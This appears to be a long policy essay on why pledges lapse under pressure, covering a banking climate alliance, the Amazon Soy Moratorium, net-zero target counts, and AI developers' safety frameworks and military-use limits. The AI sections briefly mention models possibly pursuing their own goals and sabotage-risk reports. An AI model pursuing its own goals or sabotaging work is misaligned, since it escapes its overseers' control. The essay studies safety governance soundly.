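The threat of antitrust action can explain why a bank left a joint pledge, but not why it dropped a target it had set for itself. Several of the departing banks said they would keep their own targets, but Wells Fargo dropped its targets for financed emissions less than three months after leaving. Although it could cite the risk of losing business in states such as Texas, which bars companies it considers hostile to fossil fuels from some public contracts, that risk didn't legally prevent it from keeping the targets.

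### Why each exit makes the next one cheaper

A joint pledge can collapse under a threat that by itself would drive out only one member. Suppose six banks share a pledge. Hostile officials can impose \$240 million of legal costs and lost business, split equally among the members that stay. Campaigners can impose \$60 million of bad publicity, split equally among the banks that leave.

| Banks that have already left | Cost of staying, per bank | Cost to the next bank that leaves |
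|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$40 million | \$60 million |
| 1 | \$48 million | \$30 million |
| 2 | \$60 million | \$20 million |
| 3 | \$80 million | \$15 million |
| 4 | \$120 million | \$12 million |
| 5 | \$240 million | \$10 million |

With all six banks inside, staying costs each bank less than leaving, so none leaves. Suppose one bank then has an extra \$25 million of business at risk in a hostile state. Staying now costs that bank \$65 million, so it leaves. Once it has left, staying costs each of the other five \$48 million and leaving costs \$30 million, and the gap widens with every departure. The other five therefore leave too, although the threat alone would have caused only one bank to leave.

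Real politicians don't divide their hostility so neatly, and they may lose interest once the most famous banks have left the pledge. European banks also had governments and customers at home who supported it, which is probably why most of them stayed longer.

As banks leave an alliance, the remaining members lose safety in numbers and face more competition for the business they have pledged to refuse. A bank gives up less by turning away a coal company if its competitors have promised to do the same, so it gives up more by keeping the pledge as they leave. When Barclays withdrew in August 2025, it said that most of the global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. The remaining banks also see how little criticism each departing bank gets.

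This makes it harder to judge the later departures. Barclays's explanation was accurate, and no single bank could have reversed the trend. But a bank can use other banks' exits as an excuse only for leaving the alliance, not for lending more to oil companies afterwards.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium lasted almost twenty years, and researchers have measured its effects much better than those of the banking alliance. In 2006 Greenpeace published a report on soy and rainforest destruction. Large buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart decided to stop using soy from cleared forest, which pushed traders such as Cargill to stop buying it (Imazon, 2015). The traders agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on land in the Brazilian Amazon deforested after a cut-off date, which was July 2008 for most of the pact's life.

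The promise was easy to check because satellite data shows where forest has been cleared. A working group of traders and civil society organisations used the data to find farms that had cleared more than 25 hectares and planted soy there, and the traders then refused to buy from them. In the 2022/23 season the group blocked about 2,000 properties, or 5% of the total, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). Blocked farmers often sold to cooperatives or smaller traders instead, usually at a lower price, so the pact made clearing forest for soy less profitable but did not prevent it.

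Before the pact, about 30% of new soy fields in the region replaced forest. Only 4% of the 6 million hectares of soy that farmers added between 2008 and 2024 replaced forest. That drop alone doesn't prove that the pact worked, because the Brazilian government was tightening its rules against deforestation at about the same time.

In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) separated the pact's effect from that of government rules by combining three comparisons of deforestation: before and after the pact began, inside and outside the Amazon biome, and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy. The government's rules also covered parts of the neighbouring savannah, whereas the pact covered only soy from the Amazon (UC Santa Barbara, *Success in the Amazon*). An extra fall in deforestation on land suitable for soy inside the Amazon was therefore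 probably due to the pact.

Researchers found that the soy moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation between 2006 and 2016, give or take 9,000. They add that it relied on the government's property registers and deforestation monitoring, so the traders were not solely responsible for the result. Soy farmers could still expand under the moratorium. *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that the area planted with soy in the Amazon more than tripled, and that about 1.7 million hectares of suitable, already cleared land remain.

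The pact held even under President Jair Bolsonaro, who weakened environmental protection between 2019 and 2022. Rajão and colleagues note that little forest became soy fields in those years. Bolsonaro's government made it easier for farmers to clear land, but the traders could still refuse, without penalty, to buy crops grown there.

### How the traders came to leave

That changed when the pact's opponents began targeting the traders. From about 2023, soy farmers lobbied against the pact and sued the traders for \$200 million, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Collapse of Amazon soy pact to unleash new deforestation*. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, investigated whether the traders were acting as a cartel and in 2025 called the pact "anticompetitive". Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, and other states passed laws to take tax breaks away from companies with environmental standards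 stricter than the law.

The farmers complained that the pact punished lawful behaviour. Brazilian law lets a landowner in the Amazon clear 20% of a property, but traders would not buy soy from that land if the clearing was recent, as Sá Pessoa (2026) explains in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall*. The objection is fair in principle, but it applied to few of the blocked farms. Abiove, the traders' association, assessed that 97% of the deforestation on them was unauthorised.

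The cartel question is less one-sided, because competition law normally forbids competing buyers from agreeing not to buy from certain sellers, even for a good cause. De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*, defend the pact, arguing that it reduced deforestation and that CADE overlooked its benefits to society.

Abiove, which represents Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Louis Dreyfus and COFCO, among others, withdrew from Brazil's soy moratorium in January 2026. Amaggi and Glencore also left. Together the former signatories had traded roughly 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Rajão and colleagues estimate that the large multinationals among them traded about 60%.

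### Where the pact stands in late 2026

On 12 August 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the Soy Moratorium is constitutional and ordered CADE's cases against it closed. The ruling also ended the related lawsuits, according to Folhapress' *STF extingue processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça e Cade* (2026). But the court ruled that states may withhold tax breaks from companies that take part. Three justices partly dissented because they thought CADE should decide whether the pact was valid, Richter reports in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026).

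Companies are therefore free to revive the pact if they are willing to pay for it. Its website listed no signatories in July 2026, and at the end of November *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described it as abandoned.

This pledge comes closest of the three to a forced lapse. The traders had kept it for nearly two decades, including under a government that didn't care whether they did, and the new laws penalised them specifically for keeping it. Richter reports that Abiove, their trade association, brought the case against the Mato Grosso law, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted an excuse to drop the pledge.

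Still, the traders had a choice, because Abiove said in January that individual companies could stay in the pact and give up the tax breaks. None did, and they left seven months before the court ruled. Whether they could have afforded to stay depends on how much the tax breaks were worth relative to each trader's profits, and no peer stayed whose losses could be measured. A trader that stayed alone would have paid more tax than its competitors and had to refuse farms they could buy from, so here too the first exits made staying more expensive.

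The traders may also have had less to gain from the pact than in 2006, when they created it under pressure from European buyers. Europe now takes less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports, according to a claim in NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. For soy from the Amazon itself, Rajão and colleagues put the European Union's share at 19% and China's at 30%. Some traders might have accepted the tax bill if European buyers could still have threatened to boycott most of the crop.

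The court's ruling also leaves traders with fewer excuses. A trader could reasonably cite the cartel investigation in January 2026, but not in December. The only remaining excuse is the tax penalty, which applies in the states that have passed laws imposing it.

The damage is still only a forecast. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) expect an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years. Reis works for the conservation group WWF-Brazil, which supported the pact, but the estimate is lower than some others. The 13 million hectares in the title of Rajão and colleagues' paper cover nearly all the native vegetation on soy farms, and the researchers calculate that the owners could get permission to clear only about 835,000 hectares of it. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was at its lowest in a decade in the first half of 2026,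 under a government that enforces the law more strictly.

The pact's collapse also weakens promises by companies that never signed it. About half of the companies in the soy supply chain have their own deforestation pledges, and many relied on the pact to carry them out. A supermarket that promised deforestation-free soy may have left its pledge unchanged, but it now needs another way to check where the soy comes from.

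### Are rollbacks the exception?

Despite these three cases, more large companies now have net-zero targets, according to the 2025 review by the Net Zero Tracker, where Tatlow works. Of the 1,987 large listed companies it follows, 1,245 had a net-zero or similar target, about 100 more than a year earlier. The number in the United States rose from 279 to 304 even as the federal government abandoned its own target. Straub and colleagues conclude that "rollbacks remain the exception" and call the retreating oil companies and banks outliers.

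The count is good evidence that companies have not abandoned net zero in large numbers. Companies with targets account for 70% of the group's revenue, so the count doesn't depend on small firms, unlike the count of cage-free pledges, which partly did. Part of the increase comes from better data collection, especially in languages other than English, but that can't explain much of the rise among American companies.

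However, the count shows only whether a company has a target. HSBC would count the same before and after it postponed net zero by 20 years. An oil company can drop a promised production cut without changing the count if it keeps a distant net-zero date. The count is also a net figure, so 150 new targets and 50 abandoned ones would look the same as 100 new targets and none abandoned.

Straub and colleagues examined the climate targets of the 30 largest food and agriculture companies. Between January and July 2025, the total number of targets rose slightly, from 104 to 106, but the companies dropped many that were due soon and added others due much later.

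| Target's end date | Added | Removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2029 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 2030–2034 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 2040–2044 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| 2050 | 15 | 3 | +12 |

The total does not show the net loss of 14 targets due before 2035. The researchers suggest that some companies may be replacing promises they could never keep with more realistic ones. This is probably true of some, and the newer targets are often more detailed. But outsiders can check a 2030 target while many of the managers who set it are still in their jobs, whereas a company can go decades without visibly missing a 2050 target. The sample is small and covers one sector over six months, so the shift may not be typical.

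The quality of the targets is low but improving. Only 90 of the 1,245 companies, or 7%, meet all of the Tracker's basic criteria, up from 5% a year earlier. These criteria include an interim target, a published plan, yearly progress reports and coverage of all emissions. Almost a third of the companies with a target have no plan for reaching it.

Straub and colleagues also cite a review by the accounting firm PwC, which found that nearly 85% of companies reporting to CDP had kept or strengthened their targets. Such reviews depend on companies continuing to report, and the study of 1,041 emissions targets found that many stop reporting.

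The Tracker collected its data up to 10 September 2025, before the banking alliance closed and the grain traders left the soy pact. Neither event would necessarily have lowered its count, because a company can leave the alliance or the pact and still promise net zero by 2050.

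## AI safety frameworks under competition from rivals

An AI developer that says it can't pause because of its rivals fears falling behind them, a loss nobody can quantify, whereas the extra tax a soy trader would have paid by staying in the Amazon pact could in principle be calculated. The large developers have nevertheless included provisions about their rivals in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best one to study because it published the first such framework and has kept the old versions online with a log of changes.

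### How the exit clause grew

Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause training or withhold a release if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

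Anthropic's rules for updating its policy included an exit clause. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in a "situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition didn't qualify. The company wrote in a footnote that other developers' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

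Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed in October 2024 with a much wider exit clause. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger in that case. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, while the main text still promised a pause.

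Anthropic also eased the policy twice in the spring of 2025 without mentioning rivals. In March, it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

In May, the same month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers the theft of model weights. Version 2.0 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state, while the new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that the main danger at this level came from many users bypassing a model's filters rather than from the few employees able to steal its weights.

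Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, discusses that standard in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Some people had believed that Anthropic was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time the company had. He does not give this as the reason for the May revision, but it is a simpler explanation than the official one for why Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it took effect.

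### Version 3.0

Anthropic then rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the pause commitment and lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place. Most readers understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers for more capable models, but the new one makes this a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, say this changed the baseline. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if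 rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What would let it do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause if its safeguards were not ready | A reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | To pause if its safeguards were not ready | Any frontier developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To keep its existing safeguards, and to delay only in certain competitive situations | The absence of those situations |

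The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

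The suspicious timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic published a report on the new model's sabotage risks on the same day as the announcement, although it said the model had not crossed the threshold. A draft of the rewrite had also existed for months. Still, Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was becoming hard to deny reaching it, so it can't expect outsiders to assume the timing was a coincidence.

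### The competitor scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. These promises appear in Appendix A and mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first three rows of the table below summarise the appendix. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, pointed out the case in the last row, which he considers the most likely.

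| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
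| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A strong competitor has weaker safeguards, and Anthropic has no clear lead | Nothing specific |

The promise in the first row ends when a rival catches up, so a delay could itself end the obligation. The promise in the second row requires strong evidence about all of Anthropic's competitors, so one careless developer is enough to cancel it. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so "clear evidence" that nobody else is close will be rare.

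If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals already create, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a published risk report and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report.

### Changes up to July 2026

The wording of the competitor scenarios is unchanged in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Since April, the appendix has also included a statement that the company may pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This statement partly fills the gap in the last row of the table, but it expresses only an intention. Anthropic described the addition as a clarification.

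A less noticeable change redefined "highly capable". In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, the threshold was crossed if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that probably included the automation of research. Doubling is a demanding test because progress compounds. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured in equivalent computing power, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement.

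The July version also covers the case where AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress slow. Suppose progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its former rate, and the tools double it. The overall pace is then the same as before, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating uncontrollably. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but it also means that AI could be doing a large part of Anthropic's research without triggering either of the promises that include a delay.

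Other changes have strengthened outside checks a little and loosened internal ones. The trust can now ask for an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public report. The completely unredacted version now goes to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added an exit clause to the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed and judge that lower safeguards would not add meaningfully to them. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which set no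 minimum. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival, so if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own substantially and still be more protective.

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and added that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic did much the same a year later and was criticized far more, probably because it had promised more.

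Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes. Once a rival's model made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it and so had not reached the threshold. Meta would then not need an exit clause to continue development.

These clauses seem reasonable individually, but each depends on how other developers behave. If four developers may each relax their safeguards when any other frontier developer is careless, then carelessness by a fifth that never promised anything would allow all four to relax theirs, without conspiring or even changing their policies.

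### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as they approach a red line, some of them by citing conditions about competitors. The index covers nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade each company in six areas against absolute standards. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

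| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Reviewers complained that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework four months after dropping its pause commitment. The framework grade covers how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and a detailed document can score well on all four without a promise to pause. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much dropping the pledge lowered Anthropic's grade.

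The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore their pause commitments. It names OpenAI and Meta in the same finding, but its summary makes no such recommendation for them. The institute also has a stake in the subject, since companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The finding about pause pledges is still easy to believe, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

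The low grades also make it easy for a developer to find a careless rival to cite when invoking an exit clause. The institute reports, for example, that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

### The argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances. The developer that paused falls behind and loses its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence on policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

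Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. He saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

He also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone into action. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests showed that a developer can lose the ability to prove its models safe long before it can prove them dangerous. He thinks a company that stopped work during that period would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

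The last part of the argument is that Anthropic can report the danger candidly without an automatic pause, because it no longer has its admitted incentive to avoid declaring a threshold reached. Anthropic now promises risk reports every three to six months, and nothing in them can block a release. Even Mowshowitz accepts that this probably makes the reports more honest.

The claim about rivals is the hardest to assess, because every developer can believe that its own participation makes the race safer. Anthropic may well be right about itself. But the same reasoning would justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as a worse developer was close behind. A developer that overestimated its own caution could also use it.

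The argument about honesty is better, but it does not require dropping the pause. It would support letting somebody outside the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic answers that no established organisations do such reviews yet. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to use them.

### GovAI's reply

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but later came to support it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and use the exit clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because the exit clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

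They still see a drawback to dropping the pause commitment. Releasing a model in breach of it would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. A risk report in which the company admits to unacceptable danger and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They are less worried than other critics partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

The critics' best argument starts from Anthropic's own claim that only collective action can solve the problem. If that is true, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation than it is. It could also have made more promises that it could keep whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for every major advance.

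The list of three options leaves out a short pause of fixed length. Anthropic could have promised a delay long enough to fix known problems but too short for it to fall behind its rivals. Limiting the choice to a pause that might last years or no promised pause made dropping the pledge look more necessary than it was.

### Mowshowitz's reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not stop merely because an old document says so, and he gives it credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he objects that people had relied on that promise. Supporters of the company used it to answer critics and to recruit people who worried about AI. He argues that having a good reason to break a promise doesn't remove the consequences of breaking it.

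There is good evidence that people took the promise to be binding. The 2023 policy put the commitment to pause in bold type. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from going back on its commitments later. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He replied in the discussion that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and that Anthropic might still change them.

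Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but he doubts how much people relied on it and asks who promised what to whom. He also points out that the policy always allowed revisions. He had recommended escape clauses himself in the Carnegie Endowment piece on if-then commitments, so his position has been consistent. But the right to revise a policy is different from a promise that applies only when rivals cooperate. Habryka replies that if the pledge had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written that in 2023.

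Mowshowitz also notes that version 3.0 leaves Anthropic free to cross a dangerous line before anyone else does. The old exit clause, a 2024 footnote, let the company relax its safeguards only once someone else had crossed such a line or was about to.

### Were the rivals an excuse?

The five questions used for cage-free eggs give a clearer answer here than one might expect from a pledge without a deadline.

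Anthropic was not on course to keep its pledge even before any competitive shock. It had met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called a reasonable cost, but Karnofsky describes preparation for ASL-4 as a choice between pursuing long shots and making small improvements, without the urgency of the earlier work, in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Because of what the pledge required, it would have been in trouble even if rivals had been much slower.

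Comparing AI developers with their peers does little to show whether competition forced them to abandon their pledges. No large developer has kept an unconditional pause pledge through the same competition, so there is no equivalent of Costco to show what a developer would have lost by keeping one. The developers' decisions also aren't independent, since each can point to the others to justify its own. Their shared failure to keep such a pledge might mean that it was impossible to keep, or only that nobody wanted to go first.

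Anthropic needs only its own decision to pause, so competition from rivals did not take away anything its pledge depended on. Rivals can make a pause expensive, but Anthropic promised in 2023 to arrange its finances for that expense. A pause should have been easier to bear if it kept that promise, and some of the cost is its own fault if it did not. The current policy omits the promise.

More awkwardly, the shock had not happened. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes a world in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". A grocer would struggle to justify dropping its pledge because bird flu might return. Anthropic has a better case, since warning people in advance is fairer than breaking a promise during a crisis. But without an actual shock, outsiders have nothing to measure and can't check whether the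 lapse ends when the shock eases.

Anthropic does well on reporting. It announced the change, published its reasons the same day and replaced the pledge with dated goals. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) recorded two of the goals as met by April. One was to launch ambitious security research, which it met by choosing two projects and starting work on them. Companies that delete a target don't usually do any of this. However, the goals are not binding, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them.

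The timing is also evidence against a sudden shock. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls staff discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, thirteen months before its release. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. He writes that the change was mainly a response to design flaws, and that he already knew the prospects for regulation were poor. In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the new approach to a collective action problem among developers.

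The pledge was therefore probably going to lapse anyway, and rivals were only part of the reason. Someone who read only the policy would blame rivals too much, and to that extent they served as cover. But Anthropic, which was not forced to make the change, announced it and published the other reasons, including the unflattering ones, so this is a mild case.

### Slowing down without a pledge

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached many conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

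Anthropic then slowed down slightly without waiting for its rivals. It paused some training in the summer, and in the autumn it delayed a much larger step, the main training of its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, and wrote that no incident had prompted it. No exit clause or threshold required it either.

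This is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again let safety slow it down. It also weakens part of the company's case. If a developer can stop for six weeks without waiting for its rivals, competition in February did not rule out promising a pause of that length, though it may have ruled out the multi-year pause that Karnofsky feared.

The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone the danger. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. The security work done during the delay may matter more than the time gained, but this kind of forecast doesn't measure the value of that work.

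Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks is hardly an extended period, though Amodei gave it as a minimum, and Anthropic's costs are not public. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. This is far less than the company promised in 2023, but the wait doesn't depend on anyone agreeing that a model has crossed a threshold.

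## AI ethics pledges under government and geopolitical pressure

A government can do more to an AI developer than a rival that takes its customers. It can cancel the developer's contracts, scare off its other customers and threaten to take control of its product. Governments apply this pressure mainly to promises about military and surveillance use. Google and OpenAI dropped broad promises of this kind before any government had publicly threatened to punish them for keeping those promises. Anthropic kept two narrow ones while the Pentagon was punishing it, days after dropping its pause commitment.

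### Google's list of refused uses

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After employees learned of the work, more than 3,000 signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and within a week Pichai published AI principles, including a list of applications the company would not pursue.

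Google's list of refused uses was narrower than its staff had asked for. The company said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. On 4 February 2025, it replaced its AI principles with a version that has no such list.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | Not mentioned |
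| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and checks to keep the work in line with widely accepted principles |

Both versions contain the phrase about international law, just as Volvo's new range still contains its old emissions target. The phrase does not replace the missing ban, because many weapons comply with international law.

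James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post the same day. They cited a global competition for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and wrote that democracies should lead. They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. The post did not mention that the ban on weapons was gone. Journalists discovered this by comparing the old and new principles.

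Google's old principles kept it out of weapons but not out of other defence work. It won a share of the Pentagon's main cloud computing contract in 2022, while those principles were in force. The spread of AI would be a fair reason to give up a ban on all military work, but Google never had such a ban.

### OpenAI's missing words

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still prohibited customers from using OpenAI's services to develop weapons or hurt people, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". An army could now use OpenAI's models to plan its supplies or summarise documents, for example.

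OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policies clearer. The news site The Intercept noticed the missing words two days later. OpenAI then explained for the first time that it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. That aim was reasonable, but OpenAI had announced the rewrite without disclosing the change that mattered, as companies did when they "adjusted" their climate targets. OpenAI did not blame a crisis for the change, so it was not using one as cover.

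OpenAI's general policies, as revised in October 2025, still forbid customers from developing, buying or using weapons with its services, and require the company's approval for national security or intelligence work. The Pentagon has a separate contract with different terms.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Most of the public record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

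Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

The Pentagon did not object to Anthropic at first. It gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year contract worth up to \$200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got contracts of the same size, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

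That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude, but kept those on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. For example, the government can legally buy records of people's movements, and AI could combine them into profiles of millions of people.

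### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety policy, which no longer included the pause commitment, took effect. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

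If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

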